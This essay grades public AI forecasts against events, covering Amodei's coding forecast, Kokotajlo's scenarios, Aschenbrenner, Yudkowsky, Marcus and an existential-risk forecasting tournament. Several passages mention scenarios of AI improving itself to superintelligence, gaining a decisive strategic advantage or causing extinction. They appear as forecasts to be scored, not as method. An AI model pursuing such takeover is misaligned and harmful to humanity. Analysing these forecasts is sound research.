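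Some of the traits may still be useful. Luu also concluded that accurate forecasters had deep knowledge of their subject, giving Bill Gates's Microsoft of the 1990s as an example. But Luu picked them from memory, and acknowledges that this might bias the result. One of Luu's examples also counts against relying on expertise alone. Steve Ballmer, who later ran Microsoft and had information as good as Gates's, said there was "no chance" of the iPhone winning a significant market share. Clarke and Eddy's checklist can help readers decide whose argument to read closely, but it isn't a substitute for doing so.

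### The forecast that AI would write 90% of code

On 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked in public how AI would affect jobs. He said AI was advancing fastest in programming, and forecast that within three to six months "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). In twelve months, he added, "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. He said human programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make design decisions.

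The 90% forecast therefore had to come true by 10 September 2025. But Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took him to mean everyone's code. Others thought he meant Anthropic's, because he had introduced the forecast with the words "what we are finding".

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the forecast as missed. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that the narrower reading was probably false too. Amodei nevertheless said that autumn that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added, when pressed, that this applied to many teams but not all. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, took this as a reason not to trust Amodei's offhand statements much, even about Anthropic.

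The share of Anthropic's code written by Claude kept rising. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's production systems in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in February 2025. The Decoder adds that Anthropic's leadership put the share above 90% if scripts and experimental code were included. Anthropic later reported in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing that Claude had written more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

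| What "the code" means | By September 2025 | By September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All code written anywhere | Missed | Not shown |
| All code at Anthropic | Probably missed | Met |
| Code on many of Anthropic's teams | Met, according to Amodei | Met |

If the May and September figures measure the same thing, Anthropic as a whole crossed 90% about 15 to 18 months after the forecast. Amodei had allowed six at most. The forecast missed its deadline on either of the first two readings, and a later success doesn't change that. But someone who had expected AI's share of Anthropic's code to stay in single digits would have been much further from the truth. In Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a sceptic checked the forecast after a year, having expected it to look laughable, and judged it wrong only in being "too facile".

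The second part of the forecast is harder to grade. By Luu's standard, a prediction worded as "we may be in a world" can't be wrong, so a strict grader would leave it out, even though it was Amodei's most dramatic claim about code.

Even on the narrow reading, the eventual hit is weak evidence of Amodei's ability to forecast AI in general, because a chief executive can help make a forecast about the company's own working methods come true. The measure also shows less than it seems to about jobs, which the interviewer had asked about. Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company said this almost certainly overstated their productivity gain.

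A grader can record whether a forecast came true by its predicted date and, if it came true later, how late it was. This distinguishes a forecast that was a year late from one that never came true. Giving both late and timely forecasts full credit would make it almost impossible to be wrong about anything that eventually happens. If a forecaster's dates keep turning out too early by a similar factor, listeners can lengthen the next timeline by that factor, though a single late forecast isn't enough to establish it.

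### Two public ledgers

The AI Forecast Ledger collects what it calls the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By 4 September 2026 it had logged eleven. Five had settled, and one of those was a hit. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, instead ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the next edition. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 (48%) were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses.

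The hit rates of 48% and 20% don't show that the annual report's forecasters are better at prediction than famous people. Five results are too few, since a true hit rate anywhere from about 1% to 72% is compatible with one hit in five. The two lists also contain different kinds of prediction. The report's forecasters choose what to predict and so can avoid questions they find hopeless, though they say that most of their predictions concern unlikely events. Claims become famous because they are extreme, and extreme claims fail more often. Famous claims with short deadlines also settle first. The ledger's six open entries include Yann LeCun's view that human-level AI is a decade away, so its current score mainly reflects the record of people who expected a great deal very soon. All five settled claims were predictions that AI would achieve something, so the score can't be used to compare enthusiasts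 with sceptics.

It also matters who does the grading. The State of AI Report grades its own predictions, but it publishes a reason for every verdict and doesn't edit the original wording. It advises readers to treat "partial" verdicts with suspicion, which matters most for the latest batch of two hits, five partials and three misses. The success rate for that batch is 20% if only full hits count and 45% with half credit for partials. The AI Forecast Ledger says that two AI models check its verdicts blind.

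Blind checking doesn't help if the criterion differs from the original claim. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The ledger lists this as a miss because the number of US radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That is strong evidence against Hinton's advice, but a grader would need to compare the accuracy of software and radiologists to tell whether software could read scans better by 2021.

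The ledger lists only one hit, a gold medal for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and credits it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had bet on it against Paul Christiano. But people can sensibly bet on something they think is unlikely if the odds are good enough, so winning the bet doesn't show that Yudkowsky expected the medal. Scoring the forecast properly requires the probabilities that both men gave.

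## The records of prominent dissenters on AI

Lists of famous claims combine many people's records, but a listener usually has to judge one person. Enough people have graded four dissenters on AI to make individual judgments possible. Daniel Kokotajlo and Leopold Aschenbrenner expected faster progress than most informed people did, Eliezer Yudkowsky expects AI to kill everyone, and Gary Marcus expects far less from current methods than the companies selling them do. The four rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can calculate their Brier scores. Graders have compared their statements with events, usually without a record of what other people expected on the same questions.

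### Kokotajlo's story about 2026

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like". He wrote the most plausible story he could think of for the next year, then for the year after that, and so on. In 2026 he went over the results with Clara Collier, who edits the magazine Asterisk. She calls the predictions "frighteningly accurate" in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026).

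Kokotajlo's best forecasts concern how people would use language models. He expected models to write "notes to self" before answering, which is close to the written reasoning that current models produce. He thought that by 2025 companies would care less about making models bigger than about running them longer in "bureaucracies", where several copies divide the work and check each other. Developers now call these agent frameworks. He expected training runs costing over $100 million to pay for themselves by 2023, and AI assistants to catch on in 2026. He also expected a fight over chip exports to China, but two years late, in 2024. Some of his forecasts were restrained, such as that AI would not yet have raised economic growth by 2026. Marcus, who agrees with him about little else, also says that AI has not yet raised growth.

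Kokotajlo's largest error was about propaganda. In his story, political groups use AI to persuade and censor until liberals and conservatives have separate internets by 2026. He told Collier that he was probably wrong about this, though he thinks nobody can measure AI's influence on opinion well. He also expected the chip shortage to ease by 2024, but it got worse. He was right about the outcome for agents but wrong about how companies would train them. He expected companies to train language models on games such as Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, but they used exercises in coding, mathematics and web research.

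Kokotajlo says he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. His correct predictions about reasoning, agents, assistants and revenue were also not independent, because they all follow from one belief, that language models would keep improving and companies would take the obvious next steps with them. A reasonable count is four independent predictions, of which he was right about language models and export controls and wrong about chip supply and propaganda. Kokotajlo was one of the two graders, the other knew him, and neither had a list of claims drawn up in advance.

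Kokotajlo's essay may not have been very contrarian among AI insiders. In a comment on it, Thane (2025) asked whether the best-informed people of 2021 would have found it slightly boring. Kokotajlo replied that it was less wild to insiders than to everyone else. People he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI had told him it was "about right". If so, his forecasts would have been much better than the general public's but only a little better than those of his own circle.

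This is a memory of friendly feedback, reported four years later when the essay already looked good, so hindsight bias could have improved it. Nobody recorded what probability those insiders would have given each claim, and someone can call a story "about right" while doubting half of it. Still, what the insiders believed at the time affects how much to expect from Kokotajlo now. Thane suggested that Kokotajlo's advantage might have come from paying attention to the right things when few others did, and extrapolating simply. Kokotajlo answered that this is how people make unusually good predictions. That is fair, but many more people pay attention to AI now, so the same habit should give him less of a lead.

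### "AI 2027" and its graders

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and several co-authors published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over programming at a leading company and then improves itself to superintelligence during 2027. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch, who had adapted its models to make their own forecasts, found the scenario far-fetched. Their median date for an AI that can outperform a leading company's best engineers was 2032.

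Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the pace of real events with the scenario's pace for each numerical prediction. A pace of 1 means events moved as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, in the scenario an AI company was worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after the scenario was published. OpenAI reached that valuation by October, after six months, so its pace was about a third.

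| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Largest training run | Keeps growing | Probably none much larger than GPT-4.5's, released in February 2025 |

In February 2026 they estimated the overall pace at about 65%. In July, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75% but called the analysis preliminary. The method of averaging matters about as much as that revision. The 65% is an average over categories of prediction. In February, averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking their median 84%, but the authors think these are worse indicators.

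A forecaster's score can depend on which version of the forecast is graded. The evaluator METR estimates AI models' time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, coding time horizons were advancing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the authors' 2025 model, so they were on schedule. But the authors' published graph contained an error, and progress was 0.66 times the pace it showed. A grader who sticks to published forecasts has to use 0.66, though 1.04 is more informative about whether the authors' reasoning was sound.

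Lifland and Kokotajlo cite a survey that provides a rough consensus to compare with the scenario on two measures. Its respondents, like the scenario, overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, expecting a score of 88% by the end of 2025 when the real figure was 81%. They underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half, while the scenario came within about 10% for OpenAI alone. The questions differ too much to score the forecasts against each other properly, but the dissenters seem to have done better than the respondents on revenue.

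At 65% of the predicted pace, the year from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from roughly August 2027 to December 2028. The authors expect later dates than this simple extrapolation gives, because growth in computing power and staff should slow. More importantly, no one can tell from the pace measured on benchmarks and revenue in 2025 whether AI will improve itself quickly once it does the research.

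The authors judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace. For example, they correctly predicted that computer-using agents would appear in 2025 and struggle to find users. Outside checks are useful because the authors were assessing their own predictions. An independent tracker follows 53 predictions from the scenario and classifies 27 (51%) as confirmed, ahead or on track, 4 as behind, and 22 as undecided. Excluding the undecided predictions raises the success rate to 87%. The person who runs the tracker acknowledges having found the scenario persuasive from the start.

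The tracker's main finding is that dangerous abilities have come sooner than the general progress that was expected to produce them. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports the same pattern. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI becomes good at hacking as a by-product of learning to code, and the company keeps a later model to itself. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, and described this ability as a by-product of better coding and reasoning. It gave only about 40 organisations access to the model.

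Some of the other parallels are looser. In the scenario, officials and companies sideline individual "AI safety sympathizers" in 2027. FutureSearch compares this to the US government's attempt in February 2026 to blacklist Anthropic as a supplier. Both involve politics and safety, but a reader who knows the outcome can find a match this loose for many stories. China plays a major part in the scenario but had done little that outsiders could see.

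After listing the parallels and calling them scarily close, FutureSearch's forecaster moved the date for superhuman coders forward by one year, from 2032 to 2031. That change is a useful measure of how much weight this evidence should get.

### Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the 165-page essay "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. It called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and predicted an enormous build-up of computing power, a race with China and a government project to build AGI. A scorecard from mid-2026 grades eight of its claims.

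| Claim | Verdict in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Models outperform college graduates at knowledge work by 2025–26 | On track |
| Computing power and better algorithms together give about ten times more effective computing each year | On track |
| Investment heads towards a trillion dollars | On track, ahead of his projections |
| Open models fade and the leading US companies keep their secrets | Wrong |
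| AGI by 2027 | Open |
| A US government AGI project by 2027–28 | Open |
| An intelligence explosion in 2027–29 | Too early |
| Superintelligence and a decisive strategic advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

The scorecard compares Aschenbrenner's 2027 date with other people's forecasts, including the Metaculus community's February 2026 estimate of a 50% chance by 2033. By then, most people expected earlier dates than they had when Aschenbrenner wrote, so the comparison makes him look less contrarian than he was.

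The one failed forecast of the eight was about models that anyone can download. By mid-2026 the best Chinese ones were about three to six months behind the leading private models, at a fraction of the price. This miss matters more than the other seven successes might suggest, because the essay argued that whoever guards the best models and algorithms will turn computing power into a lasting national advantage, and much of its policy programme was about guarding them. If rivals can download nearly equivalent models a few months later, secrecy provides only a temporary lead.

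Readers have disputed the verdict. One objected that the open models are still well behind and that investors clearly expect the private companies to keep an advantage. On a narrow reading, in which only the very best models had to stay private, Aschenbrenner was right. Some of the Chinese developers may also have trained their models on the output of American ones, which would make their progress less independent. The grader accepted that the margin was not huge but kept the verdict, because the models' abilities had been easily copied and Aschenbrenner had predicted in his essay that they would not be. Under a condition set in advance in the scorecard, a gap of more than 18 months for two generations of models in a row would reopen the question. As of December 2026, the gap is still a matter of months.

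Another evaluation, from March 2026, called revenue the essay's clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had sketched annualized AI revenue of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the highest estimate in March was $60 billion. A reader replied that being off by less than a factor of two, with three months to go, was not bad.

Claude did most of the research for the scorecard. For the March evaluation it also did the analysis, which Google's Gemini checked. The three "on track" verdicts amount to one bet going well, because they all depend on companies continuing to spend more on computing power. Another bet is lost, and those on AGI, the government project and China are undecided. The AGI claim may never count as a miss, because an event that doesn't happen can still have been "strikingly plausible".

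### What Yudkowsky's record contains

Yudkowsky has argued since the early 2000s that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and by 2022 he was writing as if this were almost certain. Even worried specialists are far less pessimistic. Their median estimate at the 2026 summit was a 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the governance researcher Ben Garfinkel examined Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts and concluded that people shouldn't give his estimates more weight than those of other smart people who have studied the subject for years.

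Garfinkel found two fairly clear misses in Yudkowsky's record. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive "no later than 2010". In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. He was about twenty when he made the nanotechnology forecast, and he has since disavowed everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel counts it anyway because it closely resembles Yudkowsky's current forecast about AI, in which a new technology also arrives soon and causes human extinction by default. However, the nanotechnology forecast has been shown wrong only about the date, because the technology never arrived to test whether it would kill everyone.

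Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson is harder to grade. Yudkowsky imagined "a brain in a box in a basement", a small team whose insight lets a program rewrite itself and quickly transform the world. Hanson thought he was underrating computing power and data. Events have favoured Hanson on that point, and the evidence is stronger now than when Garfinkel wrote. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, cites a report that one family of Claude models cost $10 billion to develop. But Hanson made mistakes too, such as praising Cyc, a project to type common sense into a computer by hand. It is also still unclear whether AI will leap ahead suddenly once it improves itself, which was the other half of Yudkowsky's picture.

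Garfinkel's remaining examples are arguments rather than forecasts. He argues that Yudkowsky's early case for AI risk had large gaps, and that a popular argument based on theorems about rational choice proves little about how AI will behave. If Garfinkel is right, Yudkowsky was overconfident, but no event will show who is right. Some readers also thought Garfinkel had misrepresented the original arguments.

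Garfinkel admits choosing the examples because they were bad, and says a full survey would look better. He justifies the choice by saying that Yudkowsky often draws attention to his own successes. That makes the post a reasonable reply to a selective list of successes, but the two lists together still aren't a track record, because both are selective. One of Yudkowsky's defenders complained that critics dismiss his qualitative successes as unscorable but count his qualitative failures. The complaint is fair, and a grader can address it by applying the same rule to both.

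In the comments, the AI researcher Richard Ngo called a mixed record "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground. He argued that most people without embarrassing misses had never made a large claim. He also pointed out that many people who work on AI risk had moved towards Yudkowsky's views. Garfinkel replied that someone can be unusually original without assigning unusually accurate probabilities. Ngo's first point is a good reason not to compare Yudkowsky with people who said nothing. His second is evidence of Yudkowsky's influence more than his accuracy, because developments in AI had not yet tested the central claim.

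Strict rules leave very little of his record to score. His two early misses both came from a belief that everything would change by about 2010, so they are closer to one bet than two. The clearest settled item after 2003 is the bet on mathematics, which the AI Forecast Ledger counts as a hit. His near-certainty about extinction has no deadline.

### Marcus, who expects less of current methods

Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, has argued for years that language models lack reliable reasoning and that making them larger won't fix this. He still takes their potential for harm seriously and has warned repeatedly about misinformation and dangerous chatbots.

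Marcus has also made more forecasts with deadlines than the other three. In March 2024 he listed seven for that year. At the end of the year, he wrote in *Review of past predictions* that all seven were "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for OpenAI's o3 model. A critic he had asked for a review scored them 3.25 out of 7, and thought 4 or perhaps 5 would be defensible.

| Forecast for 2024 | Marcus | Critic |
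|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 models as good as GPT-4 | Right | 0.35 (there were over 20) |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | Right | 0 |
| Price wars | Right | 1 |
| Very little lasting advantage for any company | Right | 0.8 |
| No robust solution to hallucinations (invented facts) | Right | 1 |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | Right | 0 |
| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | Right | 0.1 |

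Much of the gap between Marcus and the critic comes from wording. Only the critic counted Nvidia's profits from selling AI chips. The critic also treated the rush to try AI as adoption, but Marcus says trials don't count.

The disagreement about GPT-5 is the most interesting because Marcus's forecast can be compared with a consensus. In January 2024 a prediction market gave a 76% chance that OpenAI would release GPT-5 before 2025. It didn't, so Marcus was right against the odds. The critic gave him no credit because reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared that year and were a massive advance even though they weren't called GPT-5. It would be fairer to split the forecast and give Marcus full credit for GPT-5 and none for the broader claim. The market's Brier score on the GPT-5 question was 0.58, so even a mild dissenter who gave a 40% chance would have scored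 0.42 better.

For 2025 Marcus published 25 predictions sorted by confidence, which is better practice than most commentators follow. In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, he counts 16 of the 17 high-confidence ones as correct. But many of them were safe. He predicted that copyright lawsuits would continue, that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce within the year, and that AGI would not arrive. Elon Musk had guessed otherwise about AGI, but few informed forecasters had. Marcus also predicted that hallucinations and unreliability would "continue to haunt" AI, which stays true until models are almost perfect. None of these predictions could score much better than a consensus forecast.

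Marcus's forecast that AI agents would be overhyped and unreliable in 2025 was bolder, since the chief executive of Salesforce was promising a "digital labor revolution". Newport agrees with Marcus in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, and describes an agent that spent fourteen minutes failing to use a drop-down menu. Newport makes an exception for coding agents, which did work. He had interviewed Marcus for the story, so his assessment is not fully independent.

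The largest outside grading is davegoldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (2026), which used Claude and ChatGPT to extract 2,218 testable claims from 474 of Marcus's posts and score them as of March 2026. Marcus was right more often than wrong, especially when he pointed to specific technical faults. The number of claims overstates the evidence, since a columnist who posts that often repeats himself. With an average correlation of even 0.1 between claims, 2,218 of them are worth fewer than ten independent ones. The scoring also doesn't show how many of the correct claims other people would have disputed.

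The Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Gary Marcus* quotes Scott Alexander as saying that later models quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's early lists. Another critic, in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, objects to Marcus's claim to have warned that scaling would run out, on the grounds that it clearly hadn't. Marcus can answer that companies needed new training methods as well as larger models. But anyone who took his warning to mean that progress would stall was wrong. According to FutureSearch, METR's time horizons were doubling about every four months by April 2026.

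Marcus's long-range forecasts look less likely to hold up. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, published in May 2022, he named five things AI would not do in 2029, among them following the plot of a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and converting ordinary mathematical proofs into a form computers can check. He said he would lose if AI managed three. In June 2024 he added that a single system had to do all three. He considers this obvious from the word "general" in "artificial general intelligence", but it makes him less likely to lose, so a grader should report the result under both versions.

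Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage later drew up ten harder tasks for AI to complete by the end of 2027. They include writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making "Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries" with little or no human involvement. On 2 September 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the ten. Six days later OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes result, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Whether those count as scientific discoveries under the rules depends on how much human direction is allowed and whether mathematics qualifies as a science. But the September count is out of date, and someone other than Marcus should redo it.

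Marcus's financial forecasts have been weakest on timing. He began warning in August 2023 that generative AI might be a dud, and later said that 2025 would be remembered as the peak of the bubble. But the Nasdaq set a record in October 2026 (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, November 2026). When AI shares then fell sharply, Marcus acknowledged that high valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer than I expected". On 16 November, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Game over, man* that he thought the bubble had finally popped, and he questioned whether Anthropic's stock market listing, due that Thursday, would go well.

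Marcus had written that Anthropic would be lucky to get a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its listing was the largest on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). The shares rose 17% on the first day, to a valuation of about $1.75 trillion, so the offer price had valued the company at almost exactly Marcus's figure. By 4 December the shares were about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026), which implies a valuation of about $2.2 trillion. Marcus may yet be right about a crash, but someone who had acted on his warning in 2023 would have missed three years of gains.

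His record contains perhaps four independent bets. He has been right so far that language models would remain unreliable and that competition would keep profits down for most of the companies building them. He was far too early about the market. His view that current methods are a long way from general intelligence is still undecided.

### Timing, mechanism and danger

A dissenter can correctly predict when something will happen but be wrong about how, or get both right but misjudge how much harm it will do.

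| | Timing | Mechanism | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Close in 2021; about 65–75% of the predicted pace since 2025 | Right about reasoning and agents, wrong about how companies would train them | Overestimated propaganda; hacking ability came early; loss of control untested |
| Aschenbrenner | Investment ahead, revenue behind, AGI open | Right so far about computing power, wrong about open models | Untested |
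| Yudkowsky | Early dates badly wrong | Wrong about small teams with little computing power; sudden self-improvement untested | Untested |
| Marcus | Right about GPT-5 in 2024, years too early about a crash | Right about unreliability; disputed about scaling | Right about deaths linked to chatbots; overestimated misinformation |

Graders have tested timing the most, and all four men tended to expect events too soon. The sceptic and the enthusiasts shared this tendency, so it probably reflects how commentators choose dates more than what they believe about AI. There are exceptions, such as the chip restrictions and hacking abilities, which arrived before Kokotajlo expected them.

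The mechanisms behind these forecasts have been partly tested. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner's belief that more computing power would make AI more capable has held up well so far. But there is no evidence yet for or against their accounts of what happens after AI takes over AI research, a step that Yudkowsky's account also depends on.

The forecasts of danger that have resolved are all about limited harms, and forecasts of catastrophe have had no comparable test. Kokotajlo and Marcus, who disagree about almost everything else, both overestimated how much AI would affect public debate by now. Collier remembers that this fear was common in 2021, so they probably shared the error with the consensus. In December 2022, Marcus correctly predicted that people would soon link deaths to chatbots.

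Several of the open forecasts can be checked within thirteen months. Kokotajlo's scenario has a leading company widely using superhuman coders by March 2027, Aschenbrenner's deadline for AGI is the end of that year, and Marcus has said that AGI won't arrive by then. When Marcus wrote this, he doubted that many people would publicly disagree. By September 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was saying that superintelligence might be close, so Marcus's forecast is now bolder than when he made it.

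## Whether short-term accuracy shows who is right about long-term AI risk

Nobody can yet score forecasts of an AI catastrophe. We can score the same forecasters on questions that have resolved, but this helps only if skill on those questions carries over to judging long-term AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute set out to test this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, by asking the same people about both the next few years and the rest of the century.

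### The 2022 tournament

The economist Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock began planning the tournament in 2021. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that some people were then claiming to have predicted the Covid-19 pandemic. He and Tetlock looked for a systematic survey of expert opinion on such risks and found none. Many people were relying on the personal estimates of one philosopher, Toby Ord.

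The tournament had 169 participants. According to a post by the institute and Bridget Williams, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts, though some summaries swap the two numbers. The superforecasters had earned the title in the Good Judgment Project or done very well in later contests. The organisers found experts by advertising and contacting university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk. About 500 people applied, and the organisers' analysts decided who counted as an expert and in which field. The tournament had more questions about AI than about climate change, so the organisers took more AI experts than climate experts.

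*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that there were 59 questions. Everyone had to forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100 and answer a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions. Participants first forecast alone. They then discussed their forecasts in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and could revise them. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that each side had to consider the other's arguments. In the last stage, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants wrote more than five million words to explain their forecasts.

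The organisers set money aside for accuracy bonuses on the questions that resolve in 2024 and 2030, using a proper scoring rule. They also gave cash prizes to participants whose teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful. Because a bonus paid in 2100 would not motivate forecasters, the organisers used reciprocal scoring for distant questions, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. The published risk estimates are mainly participants' own beliefs, which earned no reward.

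The table gives median forecasts for 2100. Catastrophe means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left alive. The all-cause figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and are based on forecasts from experts in every field. The other rows use only forecasts from experts on the risk in question.

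| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | Almost the same |

Both groups used a historical base rate where one existed, and their agreement about asteroids suggests that the experts weren't simply inclined to give higher numbers. But people who were more worried about AI also tended to be more worried about nuclear war and pandemics, so a forecast of AI risk partly reflects how fragile a person thinks the world is. This could be reasonable, since AI might make the other dangers worse, or it could be temperament. Karger says it's impossible to tell which from the data.

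After four months of argument, AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed about the chance of extinction from AI. The median expert's estimate fell from 6% to 3%, and the median superforecaster's fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but only because the experts lowered their estimate so much. The superforecasters moved further from the experts' original view. Argument may have persuaded some experts, or news about AI safety may have reassured them. Dropout may also have affected the experts' median, since 51% of them left, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have held different views from those who left.

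Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, concluded that neither side had materially changed the other's views. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they run little risk of embarrassing feedback. As evidence, they point out that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. This pattern also has an innocent explanation, since someone who expects the danger to come from systems that don't exist yet has no reason to forecast anything unusual for the next two years. The believers also overestimated how worried other people were, an error that is harder to excuse.

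### How the first 38 questions turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the scores for the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. It counts 172 questions in total, probably because it treats each date as a separate question.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. Three of the questions were about how well language models would do on standard tests, and another was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

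| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But all four reflect the rapid improvement of language models. If they count as one event, the ratio is a little under 3, which is modest evidence that the experts understood AI progress better.

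The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, but this made their forecasts more accurate only on AI. Their better AI forecasts could come partly from a general enthusiasm for their own subjects.

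The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which luck could easily produce. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The typical participant nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

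A dissenter on AI should therefore have to beat both rules as well as the consensus. The trend rule matters more for alarmed dissenters and enthusiasts, because someone who correctly predicts rapid progress may have only extended the existing trend. The no-change rule matters more for sceptics.

### The missing correlation

The institute also compared each participant's accuracy with their forecasts of long-term risk. If good forecasters had tended to worry either more or less than bad ones, that would have been a reason to lean towards their view. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not hold a distinctive view of the risks.

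Karger had predicted this "muddy picture" in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, about a year before the scores came out. He called it wishful thinking to hope that two years of results would show who was right.

A correlation near zero has at least three possible explanations.

The habits that make forecasters accurate in the short term may not help much with an event that has no precedent and depends on technology that doesn't exist yet. On this explanation, some participants really are better than others at short-term questions, but we can't infer anything from this about how well they judge the risk of extinction.

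The study may also have too little data to detect a correlation. With at most 169 people, the 95% margin of error on a correlation is at least 0.15. Noisy scores also lower the measured correlation. In the Good Judgment Project, scores on two sets of ten questions had a correlation of about 0.35. If scores here are equally noisy, and the 38 questions carry about as much information as ten independent ones, a true correlation of 0.25 between skill and views on risk would show up as about 0.15, and the study could easily miss it.

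Finally, the participants may have been too similar in skill. The organisers selected almost all of them for a good record or professional knowledge, and the public's much worse scores suggest the selection worked. When people are almost equally skilled, the differences between their scores are mostly due to luck, which is unrelated to their beliefs about AI.

Many of the remaining questions resolve in 2030, and the three explanations make different predictions about them.

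| Explanation | Will people who were accurate by 2025 be accurate again? | Will accuracy be related to views on risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Skill does not transfer | Yes | No, however many questions resolve |
| Too little data | Yes, and more clearly as questions accumulate | Yes, increasingly, in one direction |
| Too narrow a spread of skill | Barely | No, unless weaker forecasters are added |

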